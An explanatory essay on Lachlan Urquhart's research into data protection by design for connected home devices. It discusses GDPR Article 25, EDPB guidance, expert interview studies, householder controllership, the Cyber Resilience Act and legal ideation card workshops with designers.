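# Lachlan Urquhart on data protection by design for the Internet of Things

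## What the law asks of designers and what Urquhart finds missing

Lachlan Urquhart is a Senior Lecturer in Technology Law and Human-Computer Interaction at the University of Edinburgh, with two law degrees and a doctorate in computer science. He studies how people who design connected products can build legal requirements into them, and much of his research concerns the European duty of data protection by design.

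The products are part of the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of everyday objects, such as thermostats or locks, that sense, connect to a network and exchange data. The term has no agreed technical definition. Urquhart and Rodden (2016), in *New Directions in Information Technology Law*, compared descriptions from six bodies, including the UK Government Office for Science and Cisco, and found recurring features. IoT devices are physical objects with a digital presence. They stay connected, respond to remote commands and rely on servers elsewhere, and several companies usually have an interest in their data.

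A smart thermostat, for example, infers from a motion sensor which rooms people use and when, sends the readings to its manufacturer's servers, and takes instructions from a phone app. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the branch of computing in which Urquhart trained, study how people use such systems and design systems around their users. They would want to know who in the household sets the temperature, who argues about it, and whether anyone understands what the motion sensor is for.

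The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs the use of personal data and has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, the people whom the data are about are data subjects, who here include the residents and a visiting aunt. The controller, here the manufacturer, decides why and how to process the data and carries most of the duties, including being able to demonstrate compliance. A company that hosts the servers on the manufacturer's instructions is a processor. Producers are firms that make products or software and may never handle anyone's data themselves.

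### Article 25 and the thermostat

Policymakers had discussed privacy by design, the idea that privacy deserves thought before anyone builds a system, for years before the GDPR. Article 25 turned part of that idea into a legal duty, data protection by design. (Urquhart often uses the older name for both.)

Article 25(1) requires the controller to adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the data protection principles into effect. Those principles, listed in Article 5, include transparency, data minimisation (collecting no more data than the purpose requires) and keeping data no longer than the purpose requires. Article 25(1) gives one example of a measure, pseudonymisation, which means storing data under a code and keeping the key elsewhere.

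The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, provides the closest thing to an official reading of the factors that determine what counts as appropriate in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The Board reads "state of the art" as requiring a controller to know what technology on the market can do and to keep up with it. If rival thermostats can learn a household's routine on the device itself, a manufacturer that uploads every movement must take that into account. Cost covers staff and time as well as money. A controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but it may not use cost as a reason to have none.

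The controller must also consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. For the Board, context includes whatever shapes people's expectations, and people expect a good deal of privacy at home. Finally, the controller must assess the likelihood and severity of risks to individuals' rights. Occupancy readings, for example, show when a house is empty. Urquhart and Rodden quote a 2014 warning from the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, that usage patterns in the home can reveal "lifestyle details, habits or choices".

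The duty applies when the controller decides on the means of processing and continues for as long as the processing lasts. The Board takes these means to include system architecture, page layout and the purchase of software. For the thermostat, the first stage includes deciding whether motion readings leave the house. If an update two years later lets an energy supplier see the heating schedule, the manufacturer has to assess the design again. The duty also covers systems older than the GDPR.

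Article 25(2) concerns defaults, which the Board likens to factory presets. By default, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data it collects, how far it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them. A compliant thermostat would ship with optional sharing switched off. It would not log movement room by room if one reading for the whole house could run the heating, and it would delete old readings on a schedule. The default also must not expose data to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention, so a public league table of household energy use could include a household only after the resident chose to join.

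Article 25(3) lets a controller use an approved certificate to help show compliance. The UK kept Article 25 when it left the EU, and by January 2026 it had changed only some wording in paragraph 3.

Recital 78, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, is more concrete. Recitals guide interpretation but have no legal force, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Data protection by design and default* points out. Recital 78 suggests minimising processing, pseudonymising data as soon as possible, being transparent about what the system does, letting data subjects monitor the processing, and enabling the controller to improve security. For the thermostat, that might mean an app screen listing every reading sent that week, and security updates for as long as the device is in use.

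In *White Noise from the White Goods*, Urquhart (2018) gives the maximum fine for a breach as €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher. This is the GDPR's upper tier. A breach of Article 25 alone falls under Article 83(4), which caps fines at €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. But a design that breaches Article 25 will often also breach one of the Article 5 principles, and those breaches fall under the upper tier.

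### What an engineer cannot get from the text

Article 25 gives the thermostat's engineer a goal, and the fines give her employer a motive to meet it. When she writes the specification, she still has to work out how long to keep data, what format to use and which sensor to leave out. Urquhart's doctoral thesis, *Towards user centric regulation* (2017), starts from this difficulty, that regulating through design has plenty of support in theory but its meaning in practice is unclear.

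As evidence, Urquhart cites a 2014 report for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which Danezis and colleagues observed that traditional engineering approaches mostly ignored privacy features. They blamed limited awareness among developers and a lack of tools. He also cites Ian Brown, who wrote in 2015 that the specifics of implementation had developed only "to a limited extent". Both sources predate the final GDPR, so they describe the engineering practice that Article 25 was meant to change and cannot show what the article achieved.

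Some of the law's vagueness is justified. A law that prescribed an encryption method in 2016 would have become outdated, and the same few sentences have to cover both hospital databases and smart light bulbs. Technology-neutral wording avoids both problems, but it leaves someone else to decide how many days "no longer than necessary" means.

That job requires both lawyers and designers, who lack a shared vocabulary. Urquhart quotes Birnhack, Toch and Hadar, who wrote in 2014 that privacy by design seems sensible to lawyers but is "anything but intuitive" to developers. For a data protection lawyer, whether data is "necessary" depends on the stated purpose, while an engineer may mean only that the program crashes without it. In *Regulatory challenges of emerging data drive technologies*, an interview with Horizon, the Nottingham research institute where he then worked, Urquhart said that law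 is unfamiliar to designers, but also that the models in IT law neglect how actual users behave.

### Does the duty reach designers at all?

Article 25 of the GDPR binds controllers, while Recital 78 says only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. Urquhart nevertheless asserts that the GDPR's definitions of controller and processing are broad enough to put the creators of new technology, from manufacturers to third-party services, at the forefront of compliance.

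The definition of a controller that Urquhart cites covers any person or body that, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means of the processing". The thermostat's manufacturer meets it if it decides to collect occupancy data on its own servers. So does an outside energy-advice service that receives the readings for its own purposes. A studio hired to design the app's screens probably does not, because it influences the means but its client sets the purposes. A firm that sells motion sensors and never sees a reading clearly does not meet it. The manufacturer's interaction designer, the person Urquhart most wants to reach, is an employee, so the legal duty falls on her company.

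So his claim is true of many companies but few individual designers. It is stronger for the IoT than for software in general, because connected devices often send data back to their makers. It does not extend to producers as a class. Morgan Lewis' *The eData Guide to GDPR*, another law firm guide, recounts that the Article 29 Working Party had asked for the duty to bind "technology designers and producers as well as" controllers. The final text leaves out designers and producers, and the EDPB accepts that Article 25 does not directly address them.

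Customers can still put pressure on producers. Rubinstein and Good (2020), in *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)*, describe the Article as binding all vendors indirectly, and the Board tells controllers not to choose suppliers whose systems fail to support compliance. This works when a professional buyer, such as a hospital ordering software, stands between the producer and the public, but less well when someone buys a thermostat for their own home. That person normally falls under the GDPR's exemption for household activity, has no duty to vet suppliers, and couldn't negotiate the product's design anyway.

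### Designers as regulators

Urquhart makes a larger argument in *New Directions*, written with Tom Rodden, a professor of computing at Nottingham. They argue that designers already regulate behaviour, whether or not the law counts them as controllers, and that IT law should therefore learn from the people who study design.

Urquhart and Rodden begin with two definitions of regulation. Philip Selznick's, the older one, limits it to control by a public agency with a legislative mandate. Julia Black's covers any "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" towards a standard or goal, intended to produce a broadly identified outcome. A thermostat that nudges a family towards lower temperatures fits Black's definition, and Urquhart and Rodden conclude that HCI designers are themselves regulators. They cite Article 25 as a case where lawmakers openly turn to designers.

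They argue that legal theory describes the people being regulated too simply. In Lawrence Lessig's model, four forces act on a passive individual: law, social norms, the market, and architecture, which in computing means code. Andrew Murray improved on this by giving individuals agency as members of a community that can make a regulatory intervention succeed or fail, but he still treats them as nodes in a network. Neither model accounts for a teenager who puts tape over a sensor. In Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, a review of a companion paper called the pair's argument "avowedly post-Lessig".

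HCI researchers learn more about users by observing households over time or involving users in design. Urquhart and Rodden cite an American study of smart locks and cameras by Ur and colleagues, with 13 teenagers and 11 parents. Participants broadly liked connected locks for their safety and convenience, but monitoring who came and went could damage trust between parents and children, and the teenagers would find ways to resist it. A law that refers to "the user" doesn't account for the fact that one user of a device may be watching another.

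The paper borrows three concepts from human-computer interaction. Provenance is the recorded history of an object, and preserving it can conflict with the right to erasure. In the paper's example, a guitar carries a digital archive of everyone who has played it, so deleting one player's data also removes part of the guitar's story. Affordances are the possible actions that arise between an object's properties and a person's abilities. Designers indicate these actions with signifiers, such as a handle that shows how to lift a cup. On this view, a right to withdraw consent does little unless the device makes withdrawal visible and easy.

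Urquhart and Rodden develop the third concept, trajectories, most fully. Benford and colleagues devised it in 2009 for theatre and mixed-reality games, to compare the path a designer intends with the path participants take. Urquhart and Rodden apply it to consent, where people are meant to read the terms before agreeing, but hardly anyone does. Urquhart and Rodden cite an estimate that Americans would need an average of 201 hours a year to read the privacy policies they encounter. Some scholars would respond by regulating how companies use data instead of how they collect it. Urquhart and Rodden prefer to keep consent and redesign it, and they use a smart thermostat as an example, which they analyse under four headings.

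- **Time.** The device may stay in the home for years, so information can arrive in stages, with consent renewed at natural points such as the quarterly energy bill.
- **Actors.** Platforms connect the thermostat to other companies, and visitors and tradespeople pass through the house. All of these people have rights, including those who never opened the box.
- **Space.** Households disagree about heating. An older relative or a lodger may want separate control over their own traces in the occupancy profile.
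- **Interface.** The screen may be tiny or absent. A beep could signal sharing with a third party, a flashing light a new kind of data, and a wave of the hand could signify agreement.

Urquhart and Rodden did not build or test these proposals, and some look doubtful. The GDPR requires consent to be informed, specific and unambiguous, and a guest's wave at a blinking thermostat may meet none of these requirements. Repeated requests could also tire people as much as long policies do. They call their goals modest, and the exercise does succeed in finding questions that a lawyer checking a privacy notice would be unlikely to ask, such as those about the lodger.

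### Three objections

Legal norms do not convert neatly into code. A program can delete a reading after thirty days, but it cannot decide whether thirty days was necessary, or whether a tenant consented freely when the landlord controls the boiler. When the GDPR was still a draft, the legal scholars Koops and Leenes rejected the idea that "data protection by design" means programming legal rules into software so that it cannot break the law. They recommended working on communication and on "fostering the right mindset" among the people who build and run systems.

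Urquhart cites this advice with approval, and it fits his position, since he wants designers to understand the law and has never proposed translating it into code. But Article 25 requires effective measures, and a team that has thought hard about privacy can still ship a thermostat that uploads too much data. The choice may also be less stark than it first looked. In *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann (2021) returned to how technology can embed legal values and proposed "softcoding" as an alternative to hardcoding.

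Legitimacy is a harder problem. Legislators answer to voters and regulators to courts, while a thermostat designer answers to a product manager. Urquhart and Rodden quote Joel Reidenberg's 1998 remark that with policy influence "comes public responsibility", and say that the nature of that responsibility needs more critical inquiry. They also refer to an argument made elsewhere that designers' focus on users is the key to their legitimacy. This argument seems insufficient. Knowing users well is a competence that advertisers also have, and it neither gives users a way to appeal against a decision nor removes the manufacturer's commercial interest in the data.

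They have a better defence, which is that designers shape behaviour whether or not anyone calls them regulators, and Article 25 at least subjects some of that influence to a public standard that an authority can enforce. On this view, designers get their legitimacy from the legislature. But the law's terms are open to interpretation, which leaves designers a lot of discretion. For example, a designer who decides that keeping data for as long as "necessary" means thirty days is making a small policy decision.

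Rubinstein and Good instead ask what kind of engineering Article 25 calls for, and they contrast two traditions. Hard privacy aims to avoid trusting anyone else with the data, and uses cryptography to keep disclosure to controllers as low as possible. Soft privacy assumes the data will leave the person's hands, so they describe it as building tools that help people make good decisions about sharing. Article 25 could produce new hard-privacy architectures, or it could just add procedures to existing practice.

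Much of the thermostat exercise in *New Directions* is soft privacy by this measure. The beeps, lights and renewed requests all concern data that the manufacturer will receive. A hard-privacy engineer would first ask why occupancy readings need to leave the house. Urquhart's argument leaves room for that question, and his later work on the Databox, which processes a household's data at home, partly addresses it. But better consent can make an unnecessary data flow seem acceptable, and the necessity requirement in Article 25(2) applies whether or not the resident has agreed.

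### How far the Board's guidelines fill the gap

The EDPB adopted its final guidelines in October 2020, after Urquhart had described the shortage of guidance. They help most with interpretation. The Board explains each factor in Article 25(1), lists design elements for every data protection principle, and adds worked examples, some specific enough for an engineer to learn from. In one, an online bookshop's order form requires a date of birth and telephone number, though the shop needs neither if the customer pays in advance. It doesn't need an address for an e-book either, so it creates separate forms for books and e-books. In another, a transport company that wants statistics on routes stops storing ticket identifiers and trims the start and end of any journey that might still identify someone.

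The Board states that Article 25 requires no specific measures and that its own lists are "neither exhaustive nor binding". A measure can be anything from advanced technology to basic staff training, which leaves both of Rubinstein and Good's possibilities open. None of the Board's examples involves a smart-home device. The Board wants information to reach people at the relevant time and through several channels, much as Urquhart and Rodden do, but its illustration is a website with drop-down menus and video clips, which doesn't show how to inform people through a thermostat without a screen.

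Derek McAuley, who later worked with Urquhart on the Databox, responded to the draft with two Nottingham colleagues. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 4/2019*, McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020) welcomed it as a step forward, but asked the Board to press technology providers harder and to name privacy-enhancing technologies that controllers could readily adopt. The final version calls producers "key enablers" and recommends that they help controllers comply, which is about as far as the Board could go under an Article that does not bind producers. Its recommendation on privacy-enhancing technologies names none, although pseudonymisation, hashing and encryption appear in the examples.

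The European project PANELFIT has published its own guidance in addition to the Board's. PANELFIT's *Guidelines by the European Data Protection Board* explains that the project's guidance covers the actual process to follow in each phase of development and gives more detail on how controllers can pass requirements to producers. Those are two of the things a design team would find lacking in the Board's document. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New FPF Report* announced a 2023 study of Article 25 that drew on more than 92 regulatory cases, court rulings and guidelines from 16 European Economic Area countries, the UK and the Board.

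The lack of a vocabulary is the gap that has changed least. The guidelines are about thirty pages of legal prose, written mainly for controllers. The Board advises small firms, among other things, to read the authorities' guidance and get professional help. This is reasonable, but it depends on someone in the firm already knowing which questions to ask. Urquhart later tackled this problem with interviews and decks of cards.

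### The position in 2026

Cambridge University Press published Urquhart's book *Accountable Design: Bringing Law into Human-Centred Computing* in November 2026, according to his University of Edinburgh staff page, *Dr Lachlan D. Urquhart*. The book calls for closer collaboration between designers and lawyers and explores how to bring legal values into human-centred design, according to the publisher's description. This is recognisably the core of the programme in *New Directions* a decade earlier.

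The scope has widened from privacy to include security, trust and safety, and the case studies now cover cities and biometric systems as well as homes. iHub's *Accountable Design* (2026), the announcement of a talk Urquhart gave in September, adds that the book deals with AI-enabled IoT systems, which he has named "Clever Computing", and that it offers design methods and a broader framework for applying them. The main idea has also shifted, from the 2016 argument by Urquhart and Rodden that designers are regulators to the emphasis on accountable design in the 2026 title. Accountability is a more promising basis for answering the legitimacy objection, because it raises the question of whom a designer must answer to, and for what.

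## What lawyers and technologists said about privacy by design in practice

Urquhart's early case for bringing law and design together rested mostly on legal texts and other people's research. In spring 2016, for *White Noise from the White Goods*, he interviewed thirteen leading UK experts on the subject, six of whom he classed as lawyers and seven as technologists. The lawyers averaged 14 years' experience and included law firm partners, an academic and a privacy policy consultant. The technologists averaged 32 years, in fields such as wireless networking, security and interaction design. The interviews were semi-structured and lasted 44 minutes on average. He recorded and transcribed them, then coded the transcripts and sorted the codes into themes. The names below are pseudonyms he gave the experts.

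The GDPR did not yet apply, so the experts were describing practice under the older law.

### Who answers for the data

Innes, a commercial technology lawyer, found it hard to say who the controller is once devices share a space. A fitness band has one user and one app, but a connected building may have a landlord, tenants and service providers, with devices that run on several companies' platforms. Any of these parties may use the sensor readings for its own purposes, so one building can have several controllers with different duties. PANELFIT's *Define the data protection roles played by all agents involved*, guidance for IoT developers, likewise lists the distribution of roles among the biggest problems with these systems.

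Allan, a specialist in digital identity, said that people have a right to see and correct their data but cannot use it against a company they have never heard of. Blair, who ran a law firm, worried more about what companies infer. He imagined a health insurer that uses fitness tracker data to set premiums and charges more both to people who sit all day and to people who play rugby.

### Why consent fails on connected devices

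Consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing personal data, but companies often rely on it, and the experts thought it worked badly on connected devices. Allan complained that many devices connect and send data by default, so the manufacturer assumes consent before anyone has given it. Findlay, the policy consultant, pointed to thermostats without a screen. The notice has to appear on a phone or laptop instead, and the company must also keep evidence that the person consented. He asked how the company would know whose phone it was. The same problem affects the flashing lights and hand gestures that Urquhart and Rodden proposed, since a wave at a thermostat leaves even less of a record.

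Blair raised the problem of new terms introduced after purchase. Someone who has paid £250 for a thermostat must accept the new terms or stop using it, and he doubted that anyone in that position consents freely. Innes again used the example of a shared building, where cameras and sensors collect data about many people who never agreed to any terms. Urquhart extends the point to visitors recorded by a home security system.

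A 2016 study cited by Urquhart gives some outside support to the complaint about information. In it, 25 data protection regulators examined IoT devices and found that 59% came without an adequate explanation of how they collected, used and disclosed personal information, and 72% came without instructions for deleting it. Better design could improve those figures, but it could do little for the customer in Blair's thermostat example, who understands the new terms but has no power to refuse them.

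### No agreed meaning for privacy by design

The lawyers liked privacy by design because it exposes risks early, when they are easier to fix. The technologists were less sure what it meant. Iain, a professor of interaction design, said he no longer knew what people meant by privacy, because their actions contradict the values they claim to hold. Kenneth, a telecoms engineer, thought nobody had explained the general idea to industry in terms it could use, and he wanted separate explanations for cars, cities and homes.

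Magnus, a chief technology officer, wanted as much data as he could get, and he regarded a demand to minimise it as an attempt to "restrict a business model". Urquhart's remedy is to make the law easier for designers to understand, but Magnus understood data minimisation and disagreed with it. A clearer explanation won't persuade someone in his position, although the threat of a fine might.

Campbell, the legal academic, was wary of using technology as a substitute for law. He compared this to digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on music, films and e-books. Copyright law allows some copying, such as for quotation or study, but the locks block permitted copies as well as pirated ones. Campbell saw potential in privacy by design as one way to implement existing legal standards. He expected trouble if technical measures replaced those standards, because the balances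 built into the law could be lost.

Lack of money was a more ordinary obstacle. Hamish, a security consultant, said that start-ups rush to get a product to market and promise to deal with security in version 2. In his experience they never do, and decisions made in version 1 limit what they can change later anyway. Ewan, a law firm partner, said that the founders he met in technology incubators had barely enough money to keep going and were thinking about investors, not data retention policies. Postponing this work conflicts with Article 25, which already applies while a start-up is planning version 1.

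### A second set of interviews, on security

Urquhart returned to these problems with Jiahong Chen, a legal scholar, in a study of why smart-home products are so often insecure. *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (Chen and Urquhart, 2021) reports interviews with another thirteen experts. Five came from civil society groups, four from industry, three from government and one from a legal services firm. Chen and Urquhart found them through gatekeepers and their own contacts, then through referrals. One interviewer conducted all the interviews, which lasted 25 to 60 minutes, between August and December 2019. Chen and Urquhart divided the transcripts between them, merged their coding schemes and checked each other's work so that neither's interpretation would dominate.

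The GDPR had applied for more than a year by then, but the complaints had hardly changed. Bob, a technology programme manager, and Mike, a managing director in legal services, both said that companies still treated privacy and security as an afterthought. Participants again described small firms that put survival first. Erin, a government researcher, said that a start-up can lose valuable time working out which of many competing sets of security guidance to follow.

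The newer study covers problems inside companies better. Bob said that technical and legal staff often "don't speak the same language". Alice, a policy adviser, described how an engineer must persuade a manager to delay a product and its profit because of a risk that may not appear for five or ten years. Mallory, a chief technology officer, said that making a device secure added little cost and that the main expense was supporting it for its whole life. An encryption library can't solve these problems, because they depend on who attends design meetings, who can stop a launch and who pays for updates years later.

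Chen and Urquhart use this to criticise the UK government's 2018 code of practice for consumer IoT security. Article 25 requires organisational measures as well as technical ones, yet none of the code's 13 guidelines deals with how a company should organise itself. They go slightly too far in calling the code's approach solely technical, since one guideline is to have a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is useless unless someone at the company reads the reports. But the code has nothing on bringing lawyers into design early or making senior managers answerable for security, which is where their participants thought practice failed.

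### How much weight the interviews can bear

Thirteen interviews of 44 minutes total about nine and a half hours, which is enough to find out what kinds of problem exist and how experienced people reason about them. Hamish's account of version 2 is useful because it explains why delay does lasting damage, and that explanation would hold even if he had seen it happen only a few times.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Urquhart attributes views to "some" technologists without giving counts, and the sample is too small for counts to mean much. Hamish and Ewan also describe start-ups from the outside, as a consultant and a lawyer. Founders, junior developers and tenants who live with the sensors might give different accounts. Urquhart chose senior people because they see across many projects, but they may be furthest from daily design work.

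The 2016 interviews took place before the GDPR applied, so they also cannot show its effect. The second study helps a little because it found similar habits afterwards. But it shares an author with the first, recruited partly through the researchers' own network, and concerned security more than privacy. Only four of its participants worked in industry at the time. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the problems persisted among the kinds of company these experts knew, though only from a UK perspective.

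### When a householder becomes a controller

Innes's question about who the controller is becomes awkward in the home, where the controller may be the resident. Urquhart took this up with Chen, McAuley and Lilian Edwards, a professor of law at Newcastle. *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* (2020) examined two doctrines that together determine the answer.

Suppose a householder installs a smart doorbell that films a plumber who has come to fix the boiler. The video goes to the manufacturer's servers, and the householder watches it on her phone. The plumber later asks for a copy.

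The first doctrine is joint controllership. Under Article 26 of the GDPR, parties that together determine the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. They must agree openly on who does what, but data subjects may exercise their rights against any of them. Chen and colleagues trace how the EU's Court of Justice widened the category. In 2018 the Court held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, because setting up the page let Facebook place cookies on visitors' devices. The Court reached the same result in *Fashion ID* (2019) for a website whose embedded Facebook "Like" button sent visitors' data to Facebook, even though the website had no access to those data.

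Chen and colleagues see little technical difference between embedding that button and switching on a device that collects data. On this view, the householder and the manufacturer jointly control the video of the plumber, because the householder chose to film her doorstep and the manufacturer decided what the device records and where the recording goes. The comparison is imperfect because the Court stressed that both Facebook and the website gained commercially, while the householder only wants to know who is at the door. But the Court has also held a religious community jointly responsible for data its members collected while preaching door to door, so control does not depend on a commercial motive.

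She could still be exempt under the second doctrine. The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", and its preamble gives private correspondence and address books as examples. Chen and colleagues find three reasons for this exemption in its drafting history. Imposing controllers' duties on private life would be unfair to the individual, unnecessary because the risks are small, and invasive because someone who keeps a diary might have to show it to everyone mentioned in it.

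The Court interprets the exemption strictly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it denied the exemption to a man whose home security camera also covered public space, so a doorbell that films the pavement does not qualify either. Chen and colleagues found that the Court had never accepted a claim to the exemption, and *Home is where the heart is* (2023) also describes the Court's interpretation as very narrow. De Conca's *Between a rock and a hard place* raises the same difficulty for owners of smart speakers and the guests whose voices the devices pick up.

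It is uncertain whether the household exemption covers a hallway camera that points only inwards, because *Ryneš* did not settle the question. Chen and colleagues believe that collecting data from outside the family, or sending data out of the home, is enough to lose the exemption. This seems too strong. An address book contains data about people outside the family, and the Court accepted in *Ryneš* that exempt activities may incidentally concern other people's private lives. The Court has refused the exemption where an unrestricted number of people could access the data or where the activity extended into public space. Neither applies to a hallway recording that only the householder and the manufacturer can open, so the householder has a reasonable claim to the exemption. The manufacturer has no such claim, because the exemption covers only individuals.

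The plumber's position therefore depends on where the camera points. If it films the street, the householder needs a legal ground for recording him, and the Court suggested that protecting her family and property could provide one. She must tell him about the recording and deal with his request, even though the manufacturer holds the file. As a controller, she is also responsible for data protection by design, although she cannot change the device's design. If the camera films only the hallway and she is exempt, she has no duties to him under the GDPR, and he must pursue the manufacturer.

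Chen and colleagues object to this all-or-nothing result and suggest distinguishing kinds of control. The system's developers have schematic control because they set the structure of the data and the rules for exchanging them. The device manufacturer has input control over what the doorbell collects, and an app developer has interpretative control over what counts as a suspicious caller. The householder has operational control because she chooses which functions to switch on. Duties would follow from these roles, so the householder would have to avoid spying on the neighbours and the manufacturer would have to avoid collecting too much data. Chen and colleagues call the scheme preliminary, and it has no basis yet in the GDPR's text.

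The same four researchers made a more modest proposal to the EDPB in *Comments on the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 07/2020* (McAuley, Edwards and colleagues, 2020). They asked that joint controllers assign each duty to whoever is best placed to perform it, so that the company with access to the video would answer the plumber. They also warned that a householder might be blamed for a data breach that a flawed product caused. The GDPR reduces that risk by letting a controller escape liability for damage, but the householder would have to prove that she was not in any way responsible for it.

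They are more worried that these burdens will discourage people from adopting technology that protects privacy. Their examples are the Databox and a home network monitor, both projects that some of them were involved in. They offer no evidence that householders have been put off, and few people buying a doorbell are likely to have heard of *Fashion ID*. Developers are more likely to hesitate because they take legal advice.

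### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), binds manufacturers of connected products even if they handle no personal data. Article 13 requires them to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and act on the results from planning through to maintenance. Under Annex I, they may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and its default settings must be secure. This addresses Hamish's complaint, at least on paper, because a company may not sell an insecure first version and leave security to the second.

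The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from the design rules unless they are substantially modified, according to Taylor Wessing's *The threat of convenient connectivity*. A doorbell that goes on sale in December 2026 can therefore lawfully fall short of those rules.

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that these duties also cover older products still on sale. A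 company can hardly meet a 24-hour deadline unless it has assigned specific people to watch for security problems, so the Act pushes firms towards the organisational measures that Chen and Urquhart found missing from the UK code.

The Act does less for privacy. Annex I includes data minimisation but measures it against the product's intended purpose, which the manufacturer chooses. *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* classes the Act as a mixture of risk regulation and product safety law, unlike the EU's AI Act, which also takes a rights-based approach. The Cyber Resilience Act does not settle whether the householder is a controller or make anyone's consent valid, and the plumber still needs the GDPR to get his video. Mandalari and Stocker also warn, in *Security and Privacy Challenges in Standardized IoT Systems*, that if a standardised requirement is flawed,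 consumer devices can inherit the flaw on a large scale.

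## Card decks that bring data protection law into design meetings

A year before Urquhart interviewed the lawyers and technologists, he helped build a tool for the designers they were worried about. Ideation cards are printed cards that a design team draws and discusses to bring new considerations into its work. Designers had long used them to think about human values or security threats. In *Playing the Legal Card*, Luger, Urquhart and colleagues (2015) made a deck about data protection law while the GDPR was still a draft, and tested it with 21 designers.

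### From a draft law to 35 cards

The researchers began by asking seven UK legal academics about four parts of the draft: notifying people of data breaches, explicit consent, the right to be forgotten, and privacy by design. They used the answers to help write the cards. On breaches, the academics cared more about accurate warnings than fast ones, and feared that people who received too many would stop paying attention. Some called informed consent "illusory", so the consent card presented it as something to negotiate over time. On the right to be forgotten, one academic worried that crude deletion tools would damage other people's rights, and the card mentioned the need to balance interests.

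Privacy by design caused the most uncertainty. The academics asked whether the duty fell on the designer or the manufacturer, and whether "state of the art" meant products on the market or prototypes in a laboratory. One warned against turning debates about ethics and law "into mere software design issues". A deck of cards carries that risk too, since it reduces each debate to a few lines that a team can get through in minutes.

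This work produced five regulation cards. The other three suits had ten cards each and covered systems, users and constraints. A system card described a product, its data and the client, such as a government department that wants to let parents and teachers track truants by location. User cards named groups such as people over 65, and constraint cards set limits such as low cost. The researchers based the systems and constraints on conversations with developers, so that designers would consider the law alongside the ordinary pressures of a project.

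### Thirty minutes and six cards

The 21 designers had between one and 16 years' experience and included interaction designers, systems architects, a programmer and an engineer. Only five, one of them a privacy specialist, had a working knowledge of data protection. Eleven had received what they called basic training, and the rest knew about it from the media or had a passing awareness.

The participants worked in four groups. Each group drew one system card, one user card, two constraint cards (Group 1 drew only one) and two regulation cards, and laid them face down. The groups started by turning over the system card. They turned over the user card five minutes in, the constraint cards at ten minutes and the regulation cards at fifteen, which left fifteen minutes to finish the design. Because the regulation cards came last, the researchers could see whether a group had thought about privacy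 without a prompt. Afterwards the groups ranked their cards by importance, both for the concept and for the technical design.

Group 3, made up mostly of systems architects, had to design a car that takes over when it senses bad driving. The car's users were ex-offenders or people on probation, and the design had to use little energy and collect as much data as possible. The group did not consider protecting users' data until it turned over the regulation cards. It had already decided to store data in the car, but for the company's sake. One architect said that a firm that knows where an ex-offender is will face "a world of bureaucratic pain" when the police ask.

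A firm that never receives the data may not have a controller's duties, but the group also planned for the car to upload data at certain points, which could make those duties apply.

One of the regulation cards required explicit consent. The group proposed projecting the information onto the windscreen when the driver sat down and treating the start of the engine as agreement. Then one of them realised that they had designed "the Ubicomp equivalent of terms and conditions", and everyone laughed. (Ubicomp, or ubiquitous computing, means computers built into everyday surroundings.) A driver who has to get to work will start the engine whether or not they agree to what is on the windscreen. The card didn't lead the group to a better answer, but it got five engineers to find the flaw in their own design within minutes, which a privacy notice written by the legal department after launch would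 not have done.

Group 1 had to design a wearable health monitor for "everyone", and complained that nobody can design for everyone. It designed a charm bracelet on which each bead stood for a type of data. Wearers consented to sharing that data by clipping the bead on, and withdrew consent by taking it off. Group 2 designed a shopping camera for people over 65 that switched itself on in shops and off at home. This would record less video, but the camera would have to detect its wearer's location. The group also assumed that its users were frail and easily confused, so the user cards could encourage stereotypes as well as sympathy.

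### What the designers thought of regulation

The clearest division was between systems architects and people trained in HCI. HCI specialists wanted to start from the user, and every group except group 3 asked to turn over the user card early. The architects and programmers tended to see data protection as someone else's job. One architect in group 4 said, "you always think of regulation as an afterthought".

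This remark became the best-known result of the study, and Urquhart and Luger repeated it to an audience of lawyers in the Society for Computers and Law's *Smart Cities* (2015). But the same architect compared regulation to seatbelt laws, which protect people from their own bad decisions. When the group's user card specified women of all cultures and faiths, he pointed out that a husband could use their health monitor to control his wife. He evidently cared about protecting users and could reason about it, but he didn't connect it with the law. Luger and colleagues found the same separation across the groups.

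All four groups preferred to keep data on the device. Groups 1 and 2 wanted users to have time to review their data before deciding what to share. Group 4 first imagined sensors in the bloodstream that sent everything to satellites, but settled for something like a fitness band because of the low-cost card. The budget limit thus helped with data minimisation, and storing data locally made the regulation cards much easier to satisfy.

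In the ranking task, every group placed the regulation cards third of the four suits, behind the system and user cards and ahead of the constraints. This is weak evidence that the groups saw regulation as a priority, because it outranked only one suit and they had just spent half of a workshop about the law discussing it.

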